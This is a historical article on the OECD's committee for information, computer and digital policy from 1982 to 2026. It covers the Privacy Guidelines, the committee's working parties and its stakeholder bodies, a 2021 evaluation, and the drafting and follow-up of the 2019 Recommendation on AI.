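# The OECD's digital policy committee from 1982 to 2026: ICCP, CDEP and the Digital Policy Committee

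## How the OECD came to have a committee on computers and communications, 1969 to 2013

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has had a committee for computing, communications and data policy since 1982, when it set up the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy (ICCP). The committee became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) around the start of 2014 and the Digital Policy Committee (DPC) in 2024.

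The OECD dates from 1961 and has its headquarters in Paris. The governments of its 38 member countries, most of them rich, use it to compare policies and agree on common principles.

### How an OECD committee works

The OECD's top body is its Council, which consists of the member countries' ambassadors and the European Commission. The Council creates committees and gives each one a mandate, which sets its objectives and term and comes up for revision every few years. Governments send delegates to the committee, which does much of its detailed work through working parties that have their own government delegates and mandates. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, drafts the papers for discussion. A committee can also convene an expert group for a particular job. The OECD states in the terms of reference for the experts who now advise it on AI that they take no official decisions on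 its behalf.

Most of the committee's business was routine. On 19 June 2008, for example, the ICCP met in Seoul under a Canadian chairman, Richard Simpson. According to the OECD's *Summary Record of the 55th Session* (2008), delegates approved the record of their previous meeting, heard a report from the Secretariat, discussed the ministerial conference that Korea had just hosted, and approved a programme of work and budget for the next two years. Most delegates came from ministries of communications, economics or the interior. The business delegation had fourteen people, from companies including Oracle, AT&T, Google and Deutsche Telekom, and was twice the size of the US delegation.

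The OECD's formal texts differ in who adopts them and how far they bind. The Council adopts Recommendations, which have no legal force, but the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to carry them out. The Council can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. A Declaration comes from the governments themselves, usually at a meeting of ministers, rather than from an OECD body. It tends to be a solemn statement of general principles or long-term goals.

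### From the Data Bank Panel to the Resolution of 1982

The committee grew out of science policy. Godin (2008), in *The Information Economy*, traced its origins in the OECD's archives and found that delegates in the 1960s worried mainly about an "explosion" of scientific literature, which they thought only computers could keep in order. In 1969 the OECD set up a separate body for computers, the Computer Utilisation Group. Bing (1984), in *The Council of Europe Convention and the OECD Guidelines on Data Protection*, gives the same year for the Data Bank Panel, the OECD's first expert group on data protection. At least one later history dates the panel to 1972, so 1969 is more reliable as the year the OECD took up the subject than as the year it founded the panel.

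Several review groups then tried to pull the scattered work together. Progress was slow, and according to Godin, the science committee that oversaw the subject gave it little recognition.

An economic argument helped to change that. At an OECD conference on computers and telecommunications in February 1975, Edwin Parker of Stanford University, with a contribution from his colleague Marc Porat, told delegates that rich countries were moving from an industrial economy to one based on information. Porat published full estimates for the United States in 1977. He found that industries selling information goods and services made up about 25% of national income in 1967. Information work that other firms and public bodies did for their own use was worth another 21% or so of national product. The total of 46% was surprisingly large for something that the national accounts did not treat as an industry,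 and it gave OECD officials a way to define their field.

In 1976 an ad hoc group on information, computer and communications policy delivered its first report, and the Committee for Science and Technology Policy created a Working Party on Information, Computer and Communications Policy. The working party received its final mandate in 1977. It absorbed the Computer Utilisation Group and the older group on scientific information, while the Data Bank Panel continued separately for a time.

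The working party's first project was to repeat Porat's calculations for the nine other countries that had usable data. The information industries accounted for about 20% of these countries' value added, and over a third of occupations involved information. The Secretariat presented these results in 1980 at a high-level conference, where the French delegate, with support from several other countries, proposed a full committee on the "informatization of society". The science committee backed the working party's promotion to a committee in 1981, and a Council Resolution of 1 April 1982 established the ICCP. Unlike the working party, the ICCP did not report to the science committee and could take its proposals straight to the Council.

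Savolainen and Wiman (1983) described the same drift in *OECD informaatiopolitiikan luojana*, writing that OECD information policy had begun as part of science policy and moved towards computers and telecommunications from the mid-1970s.

### What governments feared

Lawyers, meanwhile, were debating where data could be sent. The West German state of Hesse passed the first general data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Swedish law required an explicit permit to send personal data out of the country, and France, Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg also wrote restrictions on data exports. Legislators wanted to stop companies from escaping strict laws by moving their processing to countries with lax ones, known as data havens.

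According to *International Instruments* (2019), a chapter in a history of data protection law, however, the OECD generally saw data flows across borders as good for economic and social development, and feared that the new legal restrictions might obstruct them. This fear weighed heavily on an organisation whose business is trade and growth. A firm that kept staff records for several countries on one computer could, in principle, have needed permission from each of them. Some Americans also suspected that European privacy laws were disguised protectionism, and many Europeans thought that American enthusiasm for free data flow served the American computer industry.

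### The 1980 Privacy Guidelines

The OECD responded with a set of guidelines. An expert group drafted them, the Council adopted them as a non-binding text, and national legislators drew on them. The OECD used much the same method for AI four decades later.

The Data Bank Panel held a seminar in 1974 and a large symposium in 1977, after which the OECD convened an expert group under Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired his country's Law Reform Commission. The group probably started in 1978, the date given by Bing, who wrote only a few years later. *International Instruments* gives 1977, the year of the symposium. The group was to write basic rules on privacy and the flow of personal data, and to study the legal and economic problems of non-personal data. It had instructions to work closely with the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation, which was preparing a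 binding convention on the same subject.

The Council adopted the result on 23 September 1980 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980). At its core are eight principles:

- Collection limitation: there are limits to what anyone may collect, and the means must be lawful and fair.
- Data quality: data should be relevant to its purpose, accurate and up to date.
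- Purpose specification: the collector states the purpose no later than the moment of collection.
- Use limitation: any other use needs the person's consent or the authority of law.
- Security safeguards: reasonable protection against loss, theft or alteration.
- Openness: people can find out what data exists, what it is for and who controls it.
- Individual participation: people can see the data about them and challenge it.
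- Accountability: whoever controls the data answers for all of the above.

The part on trade builds on these principles. Under the 1980 text, a member country should not restrict the flow of personal data to another member unless the other country did not yet substantially observe the Guidelines or the data would pass through it to get round domestic law. In effect, a country that wrote the eight principles into its law gave other members one less reason to restrict the flow of data to it.

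Bing's comparison of the Guidelines with the Council of Europe's convention shows what the drafters gave up to reach consensus. The Guidelines required a collector to state a purpose, but not, as the convention did, a "legitimate" one. They also have no equivalent of the convention's list of six kinds of sensitive data, such as health, religion and criminal convictions, that received special protection. Some European laws already contained such a list, whereas American law rested on the view that data becomes sensitive through its use and context, and the drafters left the matter open. They also avoided any word that might suggest computers, even "file", so that the principles would cover paper records too.

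The Guidelines were non-binding, but they could take effect sooner than the convention because they needed no ratifications. The convention needed five to enter into force, and by mid-November 1982 thirteen countries had signed it but only Sweden had ratified it.

In 1980 about a third of OECD member countries had privacy laws, and thirty years later nearly all did. When the OECD surveyed the countries that adhere to the Guidelines for a report in 2021, every one that replied had privacy legislation. The OECD adds that these countries often call the Guidelines the bedrock of their own rules. However, Hesse and Sweden had passed privacy laws years before the Guidelines existed, so the drafters were partly writing down what national laws already contained. Later, the European Union's 1995 directive gave other countries a stronger incentive to legislate by limiting transfers of data to places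 without adequate protection. Although they were not binding, the Guidelines still had considerable influence, seemingly more as a common template for privacy laws than as the cause of their spread.

The Council adopted the Privacy Guidelines in 1980, eighteen months before the ICCP existed, so they were not the committee's work. The OECD's current background note to the Guidelines mentions the 1980 adoption and the 2013 revision in one sentence and adds that the ICCP proposed them, which can be true only of the revision.

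### The ICCP at work

The new committee's first notable text, the Declaration on Transborder Data Flows, returned to the earlier concern. Member governments adopted it on 11 April 1985. The OECD (1985) justified it by citing the growing role of computerised data in increasingly interdependent economies. The governments said they would seek common approaches and, where appropriate, harmonised solutions. The Declaration was a statement of intent, much less detailed than the Guidelines.

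For the next ten years the ICCP remained a specialists' forum. Andrew Wyckoff, an OECD official who later headed the division that served the committee, called the early efforts "relatively narrow" in *OECD Efforts to Address the Measurement and Policy Challenges* (Wyckoff, 2001). He said they adapted existing rules to new technology, and did so without statistics. The point about statistics is a little harsh, since Godin documents three rounds of data collection covering 1982 to 1989. But the experts never agreed on a full manual for measuring the sector. Australia pressed for one repeatedly, and in 1985 the Secretariat judged that it would cost too much and be too rigid.

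Ministers began to take an interest with the arrival of the internet. In May 1995 they asked the OECD for a policy report on the global information society. The ICCP responded a year later with a statement of policy recommendations, *Global Information Infrastructure and Global Information Society (GII-GIS)*. Ministers endorsed its findings, including a call for competition safeguards on access to networks, and asked for a working party to develop indicators.

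Two ministerial conferences followed, ten years apart. The first, in Ottawa in 1998, dealt with electronic commerce. The Secretariat had to rely on figures from private consultants for its background report and warned that they might be systematically high. The conference called for a proper statistical method. By April 2000 an expert group had prepared two definitions of an electronic transaction, one covering only the internet and a broader one that included other computer networks. The second conference, in Seoul in June 2008, was about the future of the internet economy. All 30 OECD members at the time, the European Commission and nine non-members adopted the Seoul Declaration. ICCP delegates noted with satisfaction how closely it matched their own programme of work for the next two years. The committee had helped to organise the conference, which partly explains the match.

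By then, four working parties reported to the ICCP, according to The IT Law Wiki. The Working Party on Indicators for the Information Society, which started in 1997, wrote definitions and model surveys. The Working Party on the Information Economy followed the economic effects of digital technology, including electronic commerce. The Working Party on Communication Infrastructures and Services Policy covered telecommunications networks and their regulation, and the Working Party on Information Security and Privacy covered the Privacy Guidelines.

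An agenda from late 2008 shows part of how a text moves up through this structure. Delegates to the communications working party had finished guidance on protecting consumers of communication services, and the OECD asked them to discuss whether they wanted to turn it into a Council Recommendation.

### Four groups from outside government

The OECD has acknowledged that for many years it co-operated with civil society mainly through two bodies, the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC) and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC). Privacy campaigners and the engineers who run the internet had no comparable standing.

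In 2007 the OECD invited the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, to co-ordinate the technical community's part in preparing for the Seoul conference. In his closing remarks at the conference, the OECD's Secretary-General, Angel Gurría, recommended making the participation of both groups formal.

In December 2008, according to the EFF, an American digital rights organisation, the ICCP accepted proposals for two new bodies, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC). According to ITAC's own history, the OECD Council gave its approval on 15 January 2009, when it adopted new terms of reference for the committee. The ICCP then approved a framework for how all four groups would take part in its meetings and those of its working parties. The OECD announced the framework in a March 2009 notice, *ICCP Committee expands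 participation of non-governmental stakeholders in its work*.

Under the new terms, the committee was to draw on the groups' views "as appropriate" and work with them within a framework of co-operation, but governments still made the decisions. Still, ITAC grew to more than 20 organisations, including the World Wide Web Consortium and ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. The NRO, a founding member that represents the registries of internet addresses, describes a regular flow of advice to the committee and its working parties.

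Kirby's intergovernmental group had drafted the original Privacy Guidelines. When the ICCP revised them, volunteers from governments, privacy regulators, universities, business, civil society and the technical community helped with the review. They saw no need to rethink the eight principles. The changes concerned practice: national privacy strategies, privacy management programmes inside organisations, and a duty to give notice of serious security breaches. The Council adopted the revision on 11 July 2013, a few months before the committee changed its name.

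## From ICCP to the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, 2013 to 2021

### The change of name

In Paris in April 2013, delegates discussed renewing the ICCP's mandate, according to IEEE's *OECD ITAC Script for Report Out to 802* (2013), the notes of an engineers' association that had sent two observers. By the autumn the committee was also looking for a new name. Its chairman was Abild Andersen, a lawyer who had regulated Danish telecommunications for two decades. In October he spoke in Bali at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. He called the old name "very complicated", according to the live captions from the IGF (2013), and said the committee was working hard to find one that was "a little more modern". He thought many members favoured "Committee for the Digital Economy".

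*Business and OECD Plan Major Conference on Internet Policy*, from the American business association USCIB, still used the old name when reporting on the committee's December 2013 meetings. On 6 January, the civil society group CSISAC's *News* (2014) reported that "CDEP, formerly ICCP" had agreed in December to revise the OECD's security guidelines. A profile of the chairman in ITEMS International's *Speaker Profiles* (2014) uses the old name until December 2013, while the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021) dates the renaming to 2014. These dates are consistent if delegates agreed on the new name at their December meeting and it took effect around the new year.

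The OECD's terms of reference for its AI experts, which date from 2024 or later, add an intermediate name, the "Committee on Digital Economy", between the ICCP and the Committee on Digital Economy Policy. This is almost the name that Abild Andersen had mentioned in Bali, so it may have been a working title. If it was ever official, it probably lasted only a few weeks. People also sometimes shortened the final name, as in the title of CSISAC's *Summary of the 75th session of the Committee on the Digital Economy* (2017).

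The terms of reference cite the Council Resolution that founded the ICCP but no Council decision on the new name, and the evaluation does not explain the change. In Bali, Abild Andersen explained it by how the name sounded and did not mention a new task. The old name stayed in use for a while. BIAC, the business advisory committee, still had a committee named after the ICCP in March 2014, according to USCIB's *Growth Jobs and Prosperity in the Digital Age* (2014). Some papers listed in the OECD's *Draft Summary Record* (2017), the minutes of a November 2016 working party meeting, still had ICCP in their file codes.

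### From an industry to a process

The more important change was in how the committee defined its field. The ICCP started with computers and telecommunications, arguably an industry with its own regulators and statistics. By the end of the 2010s, the OECD described CDEP's main role as helping countries with social and economic changes far beyond that industry.

The OECD's definitions, published in 2019, help to explain the shift. Digitisation is the conversion of analogue data and processes into machine-readable form. Digitalisation is the use of digital technologies and data, and the connections between them, in ways that change existing activities or create new ones. Digital transformation is the economic and social effects of both. A hospital that scans its paper records has digitised them. Using those records to treat patients differently is digitalisation, which concerns the health ministry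 at least as much as the telecoms regulator.

The idea was not entirely new. Porat had counted information work outside the information industries in 1977, and Abild Andersen said in Bali that half of Europe's productivity growth could be related to information technology and the internet.

The revision of the security guidelines illustrates the change. The 2002 version covered "the Security of Information Systems and Networks". In mid-2014, according to USCIB's *Multistakeholder Internet Governance Model Lauded at OECD*, the drafting discussion included whether to use "stakeholders" instead of "participants". Members expected at least three more drafts before the committee could approve a text in December. The revised text was published in 2015 as a Recommendation on "Digital Security Risk Management for Economic and Social Prosperity". To judge by the two titles, the subject had moved from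 protecting networks to managing a risk that any organisation faces.

AI received little attention at this point. CSISAC's news items for 2014 cover a new format for internet addresses, mobile payments and the Internet of Things (everyday devices that go online). The item closest to AI is about an October speech at an OECD forum in Tokyo by Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner on CSISAC's steering committee. He asked member countries to endorse "algorithmic transparency", the principle that organisations should make public the data processes that affect individuals.

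### Cancún and Going Digital

Ministers met in Cancún, Mexico, on 21–23 June 2016, according to Bommelaer and Gahnberg's *Towards an Internet for Social and Economic progress*. CSISAC's *OECD planning to hold a Ministerial on the Digital Economy in 2016* (2015) describes plans for the meeting that treated the internet as a "general purpose technology", one that nearly every industry can use, like electricity. The plans called for more work "to demonstrate" that good internet policy stimulates innovation and growth. This aim is slightly awkward for an organisation that emphasises evidence, because it assumes the answer.

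More than 1,300 people from 36 economies attended the ministerial meeting in Cancún. Eight panels covered four themes: internet openness and innovation, global connectivity, trust in the digital economy, and jobs and skills. The committee had long worked on connectivity and trust, but jobs and skills were at least as much the responsibility of the OECD's employment and education committees. Ministers adopted the Cancún Declaration, in which they called for better data on the digital economy, among other things.

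The follow-up was a project across the whole organisation, of the kind the OECD calls horizontal because it cuts across committees. CDEP's programme for 2017–18 included contributions to "Seizing the Benefits of Digitalisation for Growth and Wellbeing", which became the Going Digital project. Fourteen "core committees" contributed, with CDEP in the lead. By November 2017, according to CSISAC, the work of CDEP's 75th session was organised around the project.

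The committee had already worked this way on a smaller scale when it prepared a Recommendation on the governance of health data with the OECD's Health Committee. An informal group of 65 experts in fields from privacy law to statistics advised on the Recommendation, and the draft recommended twelve measures. Going Digital extended this kind of co-operation to most areas of government policy.

The project continued beyond a single budget period. In December 2020 delegates heard a report on its second phase, watched a live demonstration of its online toolkit and discussed a third phase on data governance. But it also took up the committee's time and attention. In November 2016, before it had properly begun, delegates to one working party asked whether the Secretariat would have enough staff and money for both the project and its ordinary work.

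### The 2018 mandate

The committee's mandate, revised in 2018, reflected this wider view. According to the OECD's evaluation, the committee was to develop evidence-based policies with the participation of groups outside government. It was to stimulate the growth of "an accessible, innovative, open, inclusive and trusted digital economy" and give policymakers the tools for a "whole-of-government" response, so that digitalisation would serve growth and well-being in every policy area.

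AI does not appear in this summary of the mandate, but CDEP's chair mentioned it in *Inside the OECD* (2022), a collection of interviews with committee chairs from the Polish foreign ministry. The chair by then was Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who had worked in the OECD's ICCP division in the early 1990s. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had announced his election on 21 November 2019 in *Yoichi Iida, Director of International Research and Policy Coordination* (2019). Asked about the mandate, Iida gave the same two aims in nearly the same words and added a third: to understand the impact of particular technologies, "including artificial intelligence, 5G and big data analytics", and design suitable policies.

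Iida's account of the first two aims follows the mandate so closely that the third may well come from it too, though it could come from a later revision or be his own addition. AI was one of three examples in that third and last aim. By 2022 the committee had been working on AI for several years, so AI seems to have been less prominent in its formal task than in its actual programme.

### The working parties

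By 2015 the committee had three working parties, one fewer than in 2008. The OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook 2015* (2015) lists them with their chairs:

- Communication Infrastructures and Services Policy (CISP), under Tracey Weisler of the United States
- Measurement and Analysis in the Digital Economy (MADE), under Luis Magalhães of Portugal
- Security and Privacy in the Digital Economy (SPDE), under Jane Hamilton of Canada

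CISP kept its old name. MADE took over from the working party on indicators. The word "analysis" in its title suggests that it also absorbed the Working Party on the Information Economy, which was still meeting in December 2013 but is missing from the 2015 list. SPDE continued the work on security and privacy. All three met in the same week as the committee, so civil society could send few people to each. CSISAC's *OECD Meetings* (2016) lists Rotenberg as attending SPDE and Claire Milne as attending CISP.

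The working parties' mandates ran for two years, which the Secretariat thought made it easier to take up new subjects. For 2017–18 the committee's leadership proposed that CISP also cover online platforms and media, that MADE evaluate how digital policies affected growth and social well-being, and that SPDE look at how better access to data could encourage innovation.

In November 2016 the working parties SPDE and MADE held a joint meeting of experts on how to measure security incidents and breaches of personal data. Policy "based on evidence" depends on such measurements, but insurers had little data on past losses, and the participants had no common definition of an incident. The EU's statistical office had tested survey questions on the cost of incidents and found that firms struggled to answer them. Egypt's delegation pointed out that a loss of reputation is even harder to measure than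 a loss of money. The meeting led to an informal taskforce with a two-year term.

Hamilton closed that meeting by saying that the privacy and security communities had to come together, but within four years the committee had separated them. CSISAC still listed SPDE as a single body in November 2017. By autumn 2020 it had been replaced by the Working Party on Security in the Digital Economy (SDE) and the Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy in the Digital Economy (DGP). Both appear in the Japanese business delegate's report by Mizushima (水島), *2020 年秋期 OECD CDEP（デジタル経済政策委員会）会議 レポート* (2020), and they reported separately to the committee on 30 November that year. The 2018 revision of the mandate, which falls between those dates, would have been a natural occasion for the split. Privacy was probably grouped with data governance rather than security because data governance had been growing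 as a subject since at least 2016.

The DGP inherited the Privacy Guidelines, which were due for review five years after the 2013 revision. According to Mizushima, delegates decided not to rewrite the main text but left open whether to change the annex or the explanatory memorandum. One open issue was data localisation, meaning laws that keep data inside a country. Russia, China, India and several others had passed or proposed such laws, which revived the old worry about national barriers to data flows. The other open issues were governments' access to personal data, which Japan's privacy regulator had raised, and a possible right for people to obtain their own data in a form they could take elsewhere.

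The pandemic had by then moved the committee online. Its sessions were normally part of a concentrated week in Paris, but the 82nd took place in six sittings of about three hours each between 15 October and 4 December 2020. One sitting was on AI policy.

### What the OECD's evaluation found

In 2021 the OECD completed an evaluation of the committee's work from 2009 to 2020, a period that includes the last five years of the ICCP. The evaluators rated relevance, effectiveness and the quality of products on a nine-point scale from Very Low to Very High, with intermediate grades between the five main ones. They rated the committee's functioning on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent.

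| Criterion | Rating | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | High | Third from the top of nine |
| Effectiveness | Medium to High | Fourth from the top of nine |
| Quality of products | High to Very High | Second from the top of nine |
| Functioning | Highly Satisfactory | Second from the top of five |

Effectiveness scored lowest, though the evidence was mixed. The quantitative analysis, which used data from the OECD's Programme Implementation Report, put the committee's direct impact on policy at "moderate". Policymakers were much more favourable in interviews. They said the committee had spotted new trends early, often ahead of their own governments and other international bodies. They credited it with treating digitalisation as something that affects all of society, and with producing a useful series of legal instruments.

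These findings are compatible. A committee can change how officials think about a subject without changing many laws, and a question about direct impact would miss much of this. But the interviewees may also have been generous to a committee whose work they knew and liked. Settling the matter would require a comparison with what governments would have done without the committee, which is hard to make. The best evidence of influence, and one that outsiders can check, is that the G20 group of large economies took its AI principles directly from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. The evaluators also described the way the committee drafted that Recommendation, with many groups taking part, as good practice for other OECD committees.

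The results on relevance are odder. Members had come to rank the OECD's digital economy work as a high priority, up from the middle of the list, yet fewer officials travelled from their capitals to the committee and several of its working parties than in the three years before 2009. This matters because officials from home ministries are the most likely to use the committee's advice, while diplomats based in Paris have many other committees to follow. The comparison may exaggerate the decline, since those three years included preparations for the Seoul conference, when interest was probably unusually high. The executive summary does not give the size of the fall or its cause.

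The OECD has advantages in evaluating its own committee, since it has the attendance lists, can question delegates and knows how its other committees work. Its criticisms also deserve some trust, because it had little to gain from reporting that attendance was down. The favourable ratings call for more caution because the governments that judged the committee relevant had also helped to choose its programme. Their high marks show that the committee did what its members wanted, but not whether the policies it recommended worked.

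The evaluators found that some countries with large digital economies engaged only moderately. They did not name these countries, but China, India and Indonesia are likely candidates. According to the OECD's *Participation Plan* (2023), China had held an invitation to become a regular participant since 2006, and India and Indonesia since 2013, but none of the three had accepted. Argentina, Brazil and Thailand accepted their invitations in 2017 and 2018.

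The evaluation ended with five recommendations:

1. Find out why fewer officials come from capitals, and act on the causes.
2. Make sure that the committee's products contribute to gender equality and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
3. Write a communication strategy.
4. Keep delegates informed about joint work with other committees.
5. Review from time to time which civil society organisations take part and why, and keep a balance of interests among them.

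The fourth recommendation arose from Going Digital, which had led to so many joint projects that several delegates, including members of the committee's leadership, found it increasingly hard to keep track of them all. The fifth arose because so many organisations were now involved that it was no longer clear what each was there to contribute, although business, unions and CSISAC had all told the evaluators that they were satisfied with their part in the committee's work.

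## How AI became a standing part of the committee's work, 2016 to 2022

### Japan's proposal and the Paris forum

The committee took up AI largely because Japan wanted it to. On 29 and 30 April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communication technology in Takamatsu. It was the first such meeting in about twenty years, according to *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, a page by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's head, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 lead international talks on non-regulatory, non-binding guidelines for AI research and development, and circulated eight tentative principles. The Japan Times (2016) had reported two weeks earlier that she would also ask for organisations such as the OECD to join the discussion.

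It is a little unclear how much of the proposal the other ministers accepted. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation by a ministry official, states that the participating countries agreed to it. But the ministry's own document list, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, lists the proposal only as "distributed material", separately from the texts that ministers adopted. The ministers probably agreed to discuss AI principles without endorsing any.

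The OECD's part began that autumn with the Technology Foresight Forum, which CDEP held every two years on a new technology. Earlier forums had covered cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things. According to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016*, member countries chose AI for 2016 with strong support from Takaichi's ministry. The forum lasted half a day in Paris on 17 November. One of the speakers, Susumu Hirano (平野) of Chuo University, later told the ministry in *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告* (2016) that people had to stand, although the event usually had empty seats.

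Hirano presented Japan's eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. According to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), they were modelled on the OECD's Privacy Guidelines.

Transparency was one of the main themes of the discussion. Speakers wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them and question the inference. Others pointed out that people often cannot decode what a machine has learned, and suggested that "explainability" might be a more useful aim. Forecasts of job losses varied widely. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, warned that making robots legal persons might let companies use them to escape liability. Some participants thought governments might have to prohibit certain uses, such as autonomous weapons.

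Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD division that served the committee, closed the committee's first AI event with a timetable. The Secretariat would do analytical work in 2017 and hold a wider discussion that September. If members agreed, the OECD could consider guidance or a draft Council Recommendation, a formal legal instrument, during 2018. The Recommendation took about a year longer than she had suggested.

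### From a conference to an expert group

G7 ministers meeting in Turin in September 2017 endorsed a vision of "human-centric A.I." and acknowledged Japan's work on guidelines, which by then had nine principles. The G7 also gave the OECD a role in the international dialogue, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an article reposted by the International Social Security Association.

On 26 and 27 October the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a conference in Paris. Speakers discussed uses of AI ranging from analysing satellite data to composing music. The OECD's summary, *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, records broad agreement that AI needed national and international policy frameworks. Such agreement was unsurprising at a policy conference, but it gave the Secretariat grounds to continue its work on AI.

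In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form an expert group to work out the scope of a set of principles, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019. The legal instrument was still not certain that October. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides that two Secretariat officials showed to parliamentarians that month, has a question mark after the words "OECD Council Recommendation on AI".

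### Who sat in the group

The group was called the AI Group of experts at the OECD (AIGO). The OECD's published membership list for it has 55 names.

| Route into the group | Members | Examples of affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 33 | US State Department, UK Office for AI, University of Tokyo |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 | IBM, Microsoft |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 | UNI Global Union |
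| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 | IEEE |
| Invited experts | 13 | MIT, DeepMind, OpenAI, UNESCO |

Not all of the government nominees were officials. Japan, for example, sent two professors, one of them Hirano. The chair, Wonki Min, was a Korean vice-minister who also chaired CDEP, the committee that would receive the experts' advice. Marc Rotenberg, who had asked OECD countries in 2014 to endorse algorithmic transparency, represented CSISAC.

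The members came from 23 countries, of which only Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were outside the OECD. China, India and the countries of Africa and South America had no government nominees. Business had four delegates, and the invited experts included people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Element AI and an Israeli laboratory of Deutsche Telekom. USCIB later wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. As a business association, USCIB has an interest in telling its members this, but the list of members makes the claim plausible.

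### What the experts drafted and what the committee settled

The group met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at MIT in January 2019 alongside a policy congress, and in Dubai that February during the World Government Summit. Two subgroups worked on what AI is and how to describe the life of an AI system from design to use. Their answers formed a large part of the group's final paper, which the OECD published as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*.

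The definitions in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) determine whom its principles cover. The Recommendation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, and so influences real or virtual environments. The system does not have to learn, so the definition can cover a program that follows hand-written rules as well as a neural network. The lifecycle has four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. Anyone with an active role in any of these phases is an "AI actor". Japan's draft had addressed only developers, but this term also covers a firm that buys software to screen job applicants and runs it.

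In October 2018 the Secretariat's outline still had three parts: general principles, operational principles for designing and running AI, and principles for government policy. The final text has two parts, and most of the operational principles seem to have gone into the principle on robustness and safety, under which AI actors should keep datasets and decisions traceable and manage risk at every phase of an AI system's lifecycle.

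Committee delegates, not the experts, developed the legal text of the draft Recommendation from the expert group's paper. They consulted other OECD bodies and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. They finished at about four o'clock on the Friday afternoon, according to *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019) by the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group with a member among the experts.

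The OECD describes this process as participatory, and it was by the standards of intergovernmental negotiation, but the experts' proposal was still classified when the Council acted on it. The agenda for the committee's July session, which USCIB published as *OECD Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2019), included a request to declassify the proposal. Until then, people outside the process could not easily check what governments had changed in it.

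### The text and its adoption

The Recommendation has five principles for everyone involved with AI. Under the first four, AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect human-centred values and fairness; be transparent and explainable; and be robust, secure and safe. Under the fifth, the people and organisations behind AI should be accountable. The Recommendation also has five recommendations for governments, which should invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem, shape a policy environment that helps bring AI into use, prepare workers, and co-operate internationally.

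Some of this is quite specific. People harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Much of the rest leaves room for judgement. Safeguards should be "appropriate to the context", and governments "should consider" long-term public investment. The text contains no prohibitions, despite the suggestions at the 2016 forum.

The Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. According to the OECD (2019), all 36 members at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June, G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the Recommendation.

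The last part of the Recommendation was probably the most important for the committee. The Council instructed CDEP to continue its work on AI, to develop practical guidance and report on it by the end of 2019, to provide a forum for exchanging information, and to monitor implementation and report within five years and regularly after that. The summary of CDEP's 2018 mandate does not mention AI, but the Recommendation gave the committee AI duties with deadlines, which it could not fulfil by holding a conference every year or two.

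### ONE AI and the Observatory

The committee turned to these duties at its next session, on 1 and 2 July 2019. Delegates discussed a draft guide to implementation and plans for an online observatory, and according to USCIB they "uniformly" praised the Recommendation. They also discussed revising the mandate of the working party on security and privacy. This suggests that the working party was still a single body then, and that it was split in two after the committee's own mandate was revised in 2018.

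The same month, CDEP agreed to create an informal network of experts, the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), based on its experience with the 2018 group. ONE AI first met in early 2020. Its chair, Adam Murray, was a US State Department official who had been a member of the 2018 group. According to the OECD's record, at one of the first meetings a White House official spoke about the right policy mix for trustworthy AI, and an adviser from the European Commission presented the Commission's new White Paper on AI.

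The network works through smaller expert groups. Under the current terms of reference, each member country can nominate up to two experts per group. The experts are unpaid and meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Co-chairs aim for full consensus but can accept rough consensus, which requires at least half the participants plus one in favour. The committee has renewed the network's mandate every year.

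Much of the network's work has been practical. In 2020, for example, its OECD.AI Expert Group on Implementing Trustworthy AI planned to agree on a survey by June, collect responses over the summer and finish a progress report in October.

The other new institution was the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website that opened in February 2020. The Secretariat had been planning it since at least 2018 and had hoped to open it in 2019. The site combines data on AI research, investment and jobs with a database of national policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites contact points appointed by governments to report new policies. The database helps officials see what other countries are doing and is the committee's main tool for monitoring the Recommendation.

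### The working party of 2022

One of ONE AI's groups, started in February 2020, dealt with national AI policies. In June 2021 it published a report on how countries were carrying out the Recommendation's advice to governments. In March 2022, according to the OECD's timeline, CDEP turned the group into an official body, the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance. In the background note to the current edition of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD attributes the change to the growing importance and scope of the committee's AI work.

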